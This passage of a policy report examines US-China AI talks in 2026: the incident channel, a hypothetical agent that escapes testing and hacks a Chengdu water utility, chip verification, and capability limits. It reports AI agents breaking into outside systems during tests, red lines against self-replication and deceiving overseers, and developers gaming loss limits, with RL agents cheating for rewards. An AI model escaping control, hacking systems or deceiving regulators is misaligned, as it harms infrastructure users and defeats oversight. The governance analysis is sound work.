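The governments also disagree about where the dialogue fits into global governance. *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun, when asked whether the dialogue would be a sufficient framework for the world, said the UN should remain the main channel. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, who supported talks with China but wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".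 Both men accept a narrow alert system, but they might not both accept a proposal to let other countries join it, even though an agent that escapes in California or Hangzhou could just as easily break into a hospital in Nairobi.

### Shenzhen, 19 November 2026

Bessent described the American plans for the dialogue in a speech in New York on 10 November. He expected the two countries to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping the technology subject to human judgement, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said the coming meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, which was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". China's public summary of the September agreement had not mentioned testing.

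Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asian and Pacific economies. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the two held hands and hugged briefly. Three days earlier the American government had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips.

Afterwards Trump told NBC that he and Xi had discussed superintelligence and thought it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails". He added that "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he said he opposed strong regulation to control the technology and would not allow it. The phrase "minimum guardrails" shows little beyond a shared attitude, because a guardrail could be anything from a ban on AI in nuclear command to a recommendation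 that companies test their products.

Bessent gave a more specific account to CNBC on 20 November, saying the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That would go well beyond Lima, because it would cover conventional weapons as well as nuclear ones. But Bessent described the agreement in different ways in the same interview. He referred first to "any military decisions", then to "major military actions", and finally said that no major operation should be launched without human involvement.

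The difference is large. If a general sends 200 drones to attack an air base and the drones select their own targets, the attack satisfies the last version, since a human launched it. It breaks the first version, since software decided whom to strike. Armed forces investing in autonomous weapons would find the last version easy to accept and the first very hard.

The Chinese account does not confirm either version. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and make sure that it "always remains under human control". This general aim is compatible with what Bessent described, but Xinhua presents it as Xi's own view, not as an agreement between the two leaders. The table compares the two governments' accounts.

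| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| The dialogue (September) | A "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits | An "AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits |
| Its next exchange (September) | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| The channel (September) | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Safeguards (Shenzhen) | Trump: both leaders favour "minimum guardrails", which they did not define | Xi: closer communication to guard against safety risks; no mention of guardrails |
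| Military use (Shenzhen) | Bessent: a human must be involved in major military operations | Xi: AI must remain under human control; no mention of a military agreement |

Both governments published the same nuclear commitment in Lima in 2024, which made it awkward for either to deny later. The only public account of the military agreement in Shenzhen is a cabinet member's recollection in a television interview. Until China confirms that agreement or the two governments publish a text, it is weaker evidence of a shared position than the Lima statement.

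### The November round and the Miami summit

It is unclear whether the exchange planned for November took place. As of 17 November, neither government had announced a date, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A week later, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article in a Chinese business magazine, still described the exchange as scheduled for that month. As of 5 December, neither government appeared to have announced that it had happened.

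The two governments may count the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen as the exchange, since Bessent had said the meeting would advance the dialogue. If so, they kept to their timetable in form only, because leaders who did not define their main term cannot have settled how officials should test a model or when they should raise an alarm. Officials may also have met in private, although a government that wanted to show progress would have had little reason to hide such a meeting.

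The leaders' next opportunity is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, which would be their fourth meeting of the year. Trump told Fox News that he expects to see Xi there, according to *Трамп анонсировал встречу с Си Цзиньпином на саммите G20 в Майами* (Life.ru, 2026). The known topics are mostly about trade. AsiaOne's report mentions tariff cuts on about $30 billion of imports from each side and the future of the tariff truce, which expires in January. The summit itself is unlikely to add much on AI, because the United States, as host, has asked the G20 not to govern the technology. It has also cut back the summit's agenda, according to *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* (Patrick, 2026).

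A useful result in Miami would be quite small, such as the names of the offices that run the incident channel or a date for the technical talks.

### What would happen if an agent escaped

The two governments still have much to decide, as a hypothetical case shows. An American developer is testing an AI agent on hacking tasks late on a Friday. The agent escapes its test network, and by Saturday morning it has broken into the control systems of a water company in Chengdu, China. Nobody at the developer intended this. Engineers in Chengdu see an intruder working very fast from American IP addresses and suspect an American intelligence agency.

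OpenAI's agents have already broken into another company's systems during testing, and at least one incident has crossed a border. EconoTimes reported that an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics during an internal exercise in June 2026. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Australia is a close American ally and had little reason to suspect an attack, but China would have plenty of reason to suspect one after a similar incident.

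| Question | In the example | What public documents settle |
|---|---|---|
| Who tells Washington? | The developer's engineers notice on Saturday and must decide whether to report it at once | Open. The agreement does not cover what companies owe their own governments |
| Does the incident count? | A break-in at a water company, with no damage so far | Open. The first American proposal covered national security events, but the agreed texts contain no threshold |
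| Who calls whom? | An official in Washington calls Beijing, or Beijing calls first to demand an explanation | Partly open. Bessent says either government can alert the other, but neither has named an office or its staff |
| How soon? | Within hours, if the call is to prevent a wrong conclusion | Partly open. Bessent expects prompt warnings, but there is no deadline |
| What do they share? | The addresses the agent uses, the systems it has reached, whether it is still running | Open |
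| What follows? | The developer shuts the agent down, the water company disconnects its systems, and China holds off from retaliating | Open |
| What if nobody calls? | China learns the truth weeks later from the developer's blog | Open |

A government can share only what it knows, and OpenAI's staff took weeks to notice what their agents were doing. California's 15-day deadline for incident reports would be too long, and those reports go to the state, not to the federal officials who would have to call Beijing.

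Deciding what to share is hard. To close the flaw the agent used to get in, the engineers in Chengdu first need to know what it is. But American companies may run the same software, and describing the flaw would then show China a way into their systems. If the American official leaves it out, the water company stays vulnerable and the Chinese may conclude that the Americans are hiding something.

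Chinese officials would also have to believe the warning. A government that had ordered an attack could use the channel to pass it off as an accident, so the officials would want proof, such as the developer's records of the test, which would reveal how good the model is at hacking. Even so, a call on Saturday morning would be far more believable than the same explanation after China had found the intruder and publicly accused the United States.

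Some observers have compared the new channel to the Cold War's "red telephone", but Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is not clear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria for giving notice and a common idea of how to respond, either country could mistake a technical accident for an attack. The United States and the Soviet Union solved part of this problem in 1971, when they agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident involving a possible nuclear detonation that could create a risk of nuclear war. That agreement specified which incidents required notice and how quickly, and the two countries already had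 a direct link for sending it.

A channel also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the American air force shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, although the two ministries had a line for such emergencies.

玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, an article from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, raises the same open questions: which incidents each side must report, how quickly, what information they must share, and what happens if one of them fails to report. The article, which draws on conversations with people close to the negotiations, also says the two countries should first classify risks together, since they cannot report a "major risk" consistently if they define it differently. According to a person involved on the Chinese side, time was short in September, and the negotiators meant to deal with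 such details in November.

### Unofficial channels

When governments are not talking, experts and former officials often continue to meet in what diplomats call Track II dialogues. *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (Ruwitch, 2026) describes an informal network of such talks at think tanks and universities, where Americans and Chinese discuss shared dangers. Participants can explore an idea without committing their governments to it, and officials can adopt it later or deny any connection with it.

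In 2019, the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy began one of the longest-running series of talks, on AI and national security. A retired American general, John Allen, and a former Chinese vice foreign minister, Fu Ying, led the early meetings. In 2024 the group published a glossary of AI terms, with notes on where American and Chinese experts understand a word differently. The governments' texts of September 2026 show why such a glossary is worth writing, since officials could not agree even on a name for the technology.

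The Lima statement is the clearest case in which these talks may have influenced official policy. The group had discussed the dangers of AI in nuclear command long before Biden and Xi took up the subject. But neither government seems to have credited the group, and American officials had been pressing China on the same point directly, so its influence is plausible but unproven.

The incident channel shows a similar overlap. In a text on shared risks, Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy warned that governments that mistrust each other could easily misread a cyber incident involving AI as deliberate escalation. Bessent said the official dialogue was meant to prevent that kind of misunderstanding. However, experts on both sides had been making this argument for some time, and the OpenAI incident had made it obvious to anyone reading the news.

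The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together scientists instead of security experts. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, and the Chinese computer scientists Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang convened the first meeting near Oxford in October 2023. Further meetings took place in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. At the second, in Beijing in March 2024, the participants agreed on five red lines. No AI system should:

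- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help
- take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence
- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction
- carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross one of the other lines

In Venice that September, the scientists called for international agreements on preparing for AI emergencies and for developers to demonstrate that their systems are safe. In Shanghai in July 2025, they warned about systems that deceive the people in charge of them and asked for red lines with compliance that outsiders could verify.

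Two months after the Beijing meeting, ministers at the Seoul summit described severe risks in terms close to the scientists' list. The scientists probably helped supply those terms, but they may not have been the only source, since researchers had used these ideas for years and Bengio was also advising governments through his own report. China did not sign the Seoul statement. Neither government has adopted the red lines as rules, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face came close to crossing the fourth.

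Some people also want to build links below the national level. In the article on the November talks, Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, says that federal cooperation might be slow and that California could first build trust and rules that others might copy. The idea has some practical appeal because the state has authority over most of the leading American developers. But a state cannot conduct foreign policy, and an alert about an attack on another country's infrastructure would still have to go through Washington.

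### Whether talks help a rival

Supporters of the talks mostly favour a narrow, technical agenda. The two countries disagree about Taiwan, trade and the political uses of AI, but both want to prevent a lone terrorist from building a biological weapon with a chatbot's help and to avoid mistaking a runaway agent for an act of war. According to EconoTimes, Kyle Chan, a fellow at Brookings, said that cooperation might begin with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, though he warned that distrust between the governments could get in the way. In such an exchange, officials could compare how they isolate an agent during a test without saying how they trained it.

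In his article for Caixin, the law professor Gilad Abiri argued that the next subject worth discussing is what developers must do before they release a system. Rules on release could prevent some of the incidents that an alert system deals with only after they happen. But such rules would be much harder to agree on, because they would restrict what companies in each country could sell, and Trump has said he would not accept strong regulation.

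Opponents in Washington fear that China would gain more from the talks than the United States. They worry that American experts might explain testing methods that Chinese developers could use to improve their own models, that Chinese negotiators might offer cooperation on safety in return for looser controls on chips, and that American companies might slow down to honour an understanding that China was quietly ignoring. Trump has said that beating China is what matters most in the AI race, and Bessent told CNBC that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models is for American laboratories to keep their lead.

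The worry about testing methods is partly justified, because a good test shows developers where a model is weak, and the questions in a test for biological weapons are themselves dangerous. The fear of cheating is also reasonable, because the two governments have announced no way to verify anything they have agreed. The worry about chips looks weaker, because Greer kept export controls out of the New York talks, and China did not cancel the Shenzhen meeting when the American government tightened those controls three days beforehand.

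Former officials who support talks reply that a warning system requires little trust. Ryan Fedasiuk, who advised the State Department on relations with China, describes the aim as coordination rather than cooperation. Two rivals can agree to tell each other when something has gone wrong without helping each other build anything, as the United States and the Soviet Union did for decades during the Cold War. In the 1960s, American officials let the Soviets learn about the electronic locks that prevent anyone from firing a nuclear weapon without authorisation, because an accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too.

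The comparison with nuclear weapons has limits. A method for keeping an AI agent under control can also make the agent a better product, while a lock on a warhead does not make the warhead more powerful. Governments also owned all the nuclear weapons, but private companies build most frontier models and may not tell officials about an accident in time. These are good reasons to be careful about sharing methods, but they hardly apply to an alert that an agent has escaped and is inside a water company's network. Officials could test the channel with an invented incident. This would show whether anyone answers and reveal almost nothing about either country's models.

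## What the cases share, where they differ and what blocks cooperation

The table below compares the eight cases. The last column gives the highest level of result for which there is reasonable evidence, even if the body deserves only part of the credit. The five levels are a meeting (1), an agreed text (2), joint evidence (3), new disclosure (4) and changed conduct (5).

| Case | United States | China | EU | Binding? | Highest level |
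|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD and UNESCO ethics standards | In the OECD; due to leave UNESCO on 31 December 2026 | In UNESCO only | Mostly through its member states | No | 5, in small part: Chile revised its AI policy after a UNESCO assessment |
| AI summits | Endorsed four of the five main texts | Endorsed three | Endorsed all five | No | 4: some companies published safety policies before Bletchley |
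| Company pledges | Most leading developers | Three developers signed at Seoul; none reports to the OECD | Some developers | No | 4: safety frameworks and G7 reports |
| Joint testing | Yes, irregularly | No | Yes | No | 3 in the Network; 5 where the American and British institutes worked directly with OpenAI |
| Scientific assessments | Scientists, without their government's backing | Yes | Yes | No | 3 |
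| Forums for all states | UN Dialogue only | UN Dialogue and the Shanghai organisation | UN Dialogue only | Dialogue no; Shanghai treaty signed, with no known duty to disclose | 2 |
| European law | Companies that sell in the EU | Companies that sell in the EU | Yes | AI Act yes; Council of Europe treaty not yet in force | 4: confidential reports to the AI Office |
| US-China talks | Yes | Yes | No | No | 2 |

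The American and Chinese governments did not jointly produce any of the results at levels four and five. When they have dealt with each other directly, they have agreed on texts. The EU takes part in seven of the eight cases and has the only binding duties in force, but it has few frontier developers.

Broad membership often goes with weak content, as in New Delhi, but the number of members is a poor explanation. The US-China talks have only two parties and have produced only a text, while the UN Panel reports to 193 countries and published a frank account of OpenAI's failures. Access to models and documents matters more. The American and British institutes found flaws in ChatGPT Agent because OpenAI let them test it, and the AI Office can demand documents. Developers will show an unreleased model to a few testers they trust, but not to delegations from 163 countries. Small groups therefore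 have an advantage when the work depends on confidential information, but much less of one when scientists are reviewing published research.

### Rivalry over chips

Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, and American companies design most of the best ones. The United States bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China. These export controls give China a reason not to disclose how its companies train their models. If a Chinese developer revealed that it had rented 20,000 American chips in Malaysia, it would tell foreign scientists something about the model but also alert American officials to a gap in the controls.

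On 16 November 2026 the American government moved to close that gap. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that Chinese companies had been renting processing power in foreign data centres, which the older controls did not clearly cover. Overseas data centres that serve companies from countries such as China, Russia and Iran must now identify their end users. Sellers also need new licences to supply advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a "higher-than-normal risk" that buyers will divert them. The rule took effect immediately, but companies with sales under way have 90 days to obtain licences, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026).

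The list of five countries shows how the rivalry affects other governments. Singapore belongs to the Network of safety institutes and led two of its joint tests. Brazil and Indonesia helped found China's World AI Cooperation Organization, and the rule gives them another reason to want a non-US supplier.

However, the Commerce Department relaxed its policy on certain chips for China and Macau in January 2026, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Officials now consider each licence application separately instead of presuming they will refuse it. Trump also suggested in November that his commerce secretary might have delayed restrictions on one company to avoid a "blow up" with China. The American government evidently weighs the controls against the rest of its relationship with China. Rivalry over chips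 makes China less likely to disclose how it trains models, but it has not stopped the two governments from agreeing to warn each other about incidents.

### Accusations of copying

A developer can also improve its model through distillation from a competitor's, in which the stronger "teacher" model answers questions or demonstrates tasks and the developer trains its weaker "student" model on the results. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a typical case. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages, which they used to further train an Alibaba model. The student does not acquire all the teacher's abilities, but its developer gets useful training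 material with far less computing power.

In April 2026 the White House accused China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to extract American AI secrets in this way, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the American cybersecurity agency CISA published a joint advisory that named six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reported the agencies' allegations that the companies had sent millions of requests through different accounts and platforms to avoid detection, and that such campaigns were the core of their development strategy.

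China's commerce ministry called the US claims about AI distillation groundless and threatened countermeasures if the United States used them to suppress Chinese companies. The ministry also said that American companies distil Chinese models, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times.

The two governments agree on more than this exchange suggests. The American agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique, and Reuters notes that it is not illegal. The dispute is about scale, concealment and breaches of contract, since OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their models' output to build competing models. At an unpublicised meeting in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials told their American counterparts that they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made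 no concrete commitments. It is also unclear how much distillation has contributed to Chinese models' progress. An American official told Reuters it was the main reason they had narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms and data.

The accusations matter for transparency because evaluators and copiers want much the same material. A model's written reasoning helps an evaluator judge whether it recognised a test, and also makes excellent training data for a student model. The Shanghai project showed that copiers don't always need a huge amount of it. A company therefore can't separate the two groups by limiting how many questions they ask, so it has to find out who is asking and have them promise not to train on the answers. This is practical with a British government institute, but a Chinese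 institute would find it much harder to persuade an American company.

Such security worries are already affecting allies. In 2026 the American government used export law to bar foreign nationals temporarily from Anthropic's Fable 5, because it feared that foreign adversaries would get around the model's safeguards. According to Chen and Li, the Financial Times reported in September that Anthropic had declined to give Britain's AI Security Institute its latest model for testing before release. Some people in the British government feared that American companies were following their own government's protectionism. If they are right, a policy aimed at China has weakened one of the few arrangements that had changed a developer's conduct, though their fear does not establish Anthropic's motive.

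### Different aims

If the three governments tried to agree that developers must test every frontier model before release and give the results to an outside body, the American government would want the rule to be voluntary. In his order of 2 June, Trump asks developers for up to 30 days' access to their most capable models before release but, as Tanner and colleagues point out, expressly rules out any compulsory licence. The EU would want a regulator that could impose fines. China already makes companies submit security assessments to the state, but it would be reluctant to let foreigners see them.

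American resistance to strong regulation comes partly from the rivalry with China. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) explains that some people in Washington see even a voluntary review as the start of a licensing system, and that this worry is strongest among those who think regulation would help China catch up. European officials rely on law because they cannot count on the goodwill of companies based elsewhere. This has caused repeated disputes with Washington, which sees European rules as a burden on American industry.

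China's public position stresses sovereignty, meaning each state's right to govern AI on its own territory, and development, meaning access to the technology for poorer countries. The conclusion of many foreign officials that China cares little about extreme risks is increasingly hard to believe. In November 2026 Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, which warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It also warned that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

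An essay does not commit the government to anything, and a government can use warnings about AI to argue for tighter political control. But earlier official technical guidance gives similar warnings. In September 2025 a Chinese standards committee issued version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework. The framework covers loss of control and the misuse of AI for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and it includes a system for grading risks. American and European officials worry about the same dangers, so the governments disagree more about who should have the power to prevent them than about what they are.

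Shared values do not guarantee agreement either. G7 leaders adopted nine declarations at their Evian summit in June 2026 but did not mention the Hiroshima reporting framework in any of them, although the OECD had relaunched it about three weeks earlier. They did promise coordinated measures against AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Governments give up very little by accepting a common rule on such material, since nobody defends it and no government expects to gain an advantage from it. They would give up far more by accepting a rule that delayed their country's best model.

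### Offices with skill and offices with authority

Even if Trump and Xi agreed on a rule, their officials might struggle to carry it out. The Asia Society briefing describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both capitals, where the people who know how to test frontier models are not the people who can give orders.

Most of the US government's AI testing expertise is in the Commerce Department's center, now called CAISI, which depends on voluntary agreements with companies and cannot block a release. The NSA has more power and strong cyber skills, but much of its work is secret, and its own cyber operations make it an awkward choice for talks with China. The Energy Department has run classified tests of Anthropic's models for nuclear risks since April 2024. The State Department has arms control specialists. The Treasury leads the talks with China because they grew out of trade negotiations,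 but it has few AI staff and no tradition of working on the subject.

Responsibility in Beijing is just as scattered. The Cyberspace Administration of China approves generative AI services and focuses on controlling information. Other ministries handle industrial policy, planning and public security, and the armed forces have their own channel to the leadership. The foreign ministry can negotiate but cannot direct any of these bodies. The China AI Safety and Development Association does not run tests itself, but some of its members do. One of those members, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is on an American trade blacklist, which would complicate any joint work.

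Suppose the two governments wanted to agree on how well a model must be able to hack before its developer has to add safeguards. CAISI could explain how to measure this, but its staff could not tell the Chinese what the American threshold is, because it is classified. Bessent's team could take a proposal to the White House but would need other agencies to judge whether it made technical sense. On the Chinese side, the Shanghai AI Laboratory could run the tests, but Vice-Premier He Lifeng's trade negotiators could not promise that the security services would accept the result.

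Asia Society also blames this gap for the failure of the 2024 Geneva talks, which it says both governments staffed with generalists, but Brookings described the American delegation as technical experts. The two accounts may be compatible, because a delegation can include experts without a permanent office to continue its work. The change of president and the quarrel over Taiwan probably did at least as much damage as this gap.

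Combining technical staff and legal authority in one office would not solve everything either. The EU's AI Office has both, and it still cannot be sure that the law covers tests inside a laboratory. The British and American institutes had no power over OpenAI, yet the company fixed the flaws they found. The gap between expertise and authority is most serious for ambitious agreements, such as shared thresholds. An incident channel needs little more than a few well-informed officials on duty who can reach their leaders quickly.

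Asia Society suggests that talks on biological and nuclear risks might make progress sooner than talks on cyberattacks, because neither government wants biological or nuclear weapons to spread to other groups. Cyberattacks are a more sensitive subject because each country suspects the other of attacking its networks. But the incidents of 2026 involved hacking, so the two governments have started with the more sensitive subject.

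### What each side could check

Governments that mistrust each other need ways to verify that the others are keeping their promises. These methods differ in how much they reveal and in whether anyone can use them yet.

| What inspectors check | What they would learn | What they would miss | Use by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | How many a company has bought and where they are | Smuggled chips, and what any chip is computing | Partial: customer checks and some site visits outside China |
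| Large data centres | Their size and rough power supply, from satellite images and electricity records | Who is using them and for what | Possible without the other country's consent |
| Training records | The computing power that went into a model | Runs that a company leaves out of its records | Companies report to the EU; rivals have no agreed method |
| Models on sale | Their abilities and the strength of their safeguards | Stronger models kept inside the company | Works now, without the developer's help |
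| Work inside a company | Unreleased models, staff concerns and internal safeguards | Whatever the company keeps from the evaluators | Started at two American companies |

Chips attract the most interest because, unlike models, they are physical objects that a developer cannot copy. An inspector who knows how many chips a company has can estimate the largest model it could have trained:

training total = chips × operations per second × share of capacity in use × seconds

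For example, a company might have 30,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second. If it uses them at 40% of capacity for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds), the total is about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is nine times the EU's threshold for systemic risk and just under California's threshold for a frontier model. An inspector who found only 3,000 chips could rule out a run of this size in 90 days, unless the company had more chips elsewhere.

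The estimate is only an upper limit, because the company may have used the same chips half the time to answer customers' questions. A better training method, or data distilled from a competitor, could also make a model more capable than its computing power suggests.

Inspectors also have to know where the chips are. In 2024, the US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. ABC News reports that American agents and Singapore police made on-site checks in June 2025, and the criminal investigation was still open in November 2026. Inspections in China would be far harder, given that this case has taken so long in a friendly country with a cooperative police force.

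Some American senators want the Commerce Department to track AI chips. One way is to send a chip a coded message and time its reply. A signal travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and Singapore is roughly 2,600 kilometres from Shenzhen, so the round trip would take at least 26 milliseconds. A chip that replies to a server in Singapore within five milliseconds must be less than 500 kilometres away. But a chip in Malaysia would pass this test even if a company in Shenzhen were renting it, which is why the November rule makes data centres identify their users.

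Testing released models is the most useful method today. The American and British institutes measured the hacking ability of Moonshot's Kimi K3 without needing China's permission, and Chinese researchers can test many American models in much the same way. But the most worrying incidents of 2026 happened inside companies. The evaluators now working at Anthropic and OpenAI can see some of what happens there, and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that such evaluators also monitor how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the company's AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. China has no clear equivalent. According to Asia Society, China's testers do not appear to work as closely with developers as the American center's do.

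The most thorough checks on AI models are also the ones that most resemble spying. Chinese researchers argue, correctly, that nobody can properly assess a model without access to it, but officials in Washington tend to see this as a request for American technology. A government that accepts inspections wants to prove only that it has kept its promise, but an on-site inspector may also learn how to build a better model. Until somebody develops a way to prove compliance without revealing that knowledge, governments are more likely to accept checks on chips and buildings than on training.

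### No agreed yardstick

Inspectors can enforce a limit only if everyone measures the same thing. The 2023 call for a pause on models "more powerful than GPT-4" included no measure of power, and the ministers who wanted thresholds after Seoul never presented any. OpenAI proposed a candidate measure in November 2026.

In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), developers would have to show they have enough safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improve. OpenAI argued that the rules must be shared so that cautious companies do not fall behind, and said its own pause in September had come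 "at a real competitive cost".

The measure OpenAI prefers is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A language model reads text one token at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. If *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then:

loss = the average of −ln(*p*) over all the tokens

perplexity = *e* raised to the power of the loss

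If a model always gives the right token a probability of one half, its loss is 0.69 and its perplexity is 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. If the probability is always one quarter, the loss is 1.39 and the perplexity is 4, so lower scores are better on both measures. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects further "transformative capabilities" when the loss on his company's test reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, though he does not know what they will be.

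That uncertainty is the best argument for the measure, because a test for hacking or biology can reveal only an ability that somebody thought to look for. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that predicting text underlies most of what models can do, so one number could indicate general progress. He also published OpenAI's own scores, though he acknowledged that they would help competitors see where the company stands.

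Two companies can't compare their models' pretraining losses if they measure them on different texts, because some texts are easier to predict than others. According to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), OpenAI measured its models on a private collection of its own code. Another developer can't repeat that test without the code.

Companies also divide text into tokens differently. As Davidmanheim (2026) explained in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its perplexity per token. An invented example shows the effect. Two models predict a 1,000-word text equally well, so that each has a total loss of 1,000 over the whole text:

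| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Total loss | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Tokens in the text | 1,250 | 1,600 |
| Loss per token | 0.80 | 0.625 |
| Has it passed a limit of 0.70? | No | Yes |

Company B would have to stop and Company A could continue, even though their models are equally good at the task. The companies could solve this problem by measuring the loss on the same text and dividing the total by the number of characters instead of tokens. Similarly, in the Llama tests of 2024, institutes got different scores for the same model until they compared their methods.

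Even with a common text, loss would have other weaknesses as the basis for a limit. On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied by publishing the company's loss curve and offering to work with others on shared measures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) agrees that loss is an excellent research tool but argues that using it to set a limit has three drawbacks: it misses much of what makes models capable, it is easy to manipulate, and it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

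An example shows all three. Loss is measured after a model's initial training on text, before reinforcement learning teaches it to solve problems and use tools. Suppose the agreed test uses computer code. A developer close to the limit could leave some code out of the initial training, so that its model predicts the test badly, and then teach it to program through reinforcement learning. The finished model might be excellent at hacking even though its score was within the limit. The limit would also have encouraged the developer to rely more on reinforcement learning, the kind of training in which agents learn to cheat for rewards.

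A limit must also leave regulators enough time to act. Cotra and Denain found that the loss on OpenAI's test fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. If regulators had set a limit 0.03 below the best model's score, they would have had about 16 months to prepare at the old pace but only ten weeks at the new one, which is less than governments usually need to arrange a summit.

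OpenAI did not suggest where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it, so its proposal is still far from a workable agreement. But in the exchange, two direct competitors published new, commercially sensitive figures within two weeks of each other, without any multilateral body asking them to. Both companies are American, so this is weak evidence that Chinese developers would do the same.

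### A treaty between rivals

Nuclear rivals have reached serious agreements despite mistrusting each other, although some people conclude from these obstacles that the United States and China mistrust each other too much to do so. In December 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, even though each had thousands of nuclear weapons aimed at the other. Soviet negotiators had walked out of the talks in November 1983, and negotiations did not resume until March 1985.

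The two governments relied on inspection instead of trust. They exchanged lists of their missiles and bases, watched each other destroy the weapons and visited sites at short notice. American inspectors were stationed outside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia, and Soviet inspectors outside one in Utah. Votkinsk still made a permitted long-range missile whose first stage closely resembled a banned missile's, so the Americans checked what came through the gates. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles.

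The treaty shows that rivals can accept intrusive checks when both would be safer and each can detect cheating. But such agreements can take a long time to reach. This one came six years after formal talks began in 1981, and AI developers may train several generations of models in that time.

Other differences are harder to overcome. Missiles are large and have to be built in factories, while a thief can copy a trained model onto a few disks. Inspectors at Votkinsk could tell whether a missile was legal by measuring it, but a data centre looks the same from outside whether its chips are training a dangerous model or translating text. The two governments could give up one kind of missile and keep many others, but AI companies expect the next generation of models to earn them a lot of money.

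The treaty's inspections ended in 2001, the United States accused Russia in 2014 of violating it with a new cruise missile, and the Americans withdrew in 2019. The closest equivalent for AI would be an agreement on very large data centres and the chips inside them, which inspectors can at least find and count. A limit on what models can do would need a common measure of capability and a way to inspect a rival's laboratory, and the two governments have neither.
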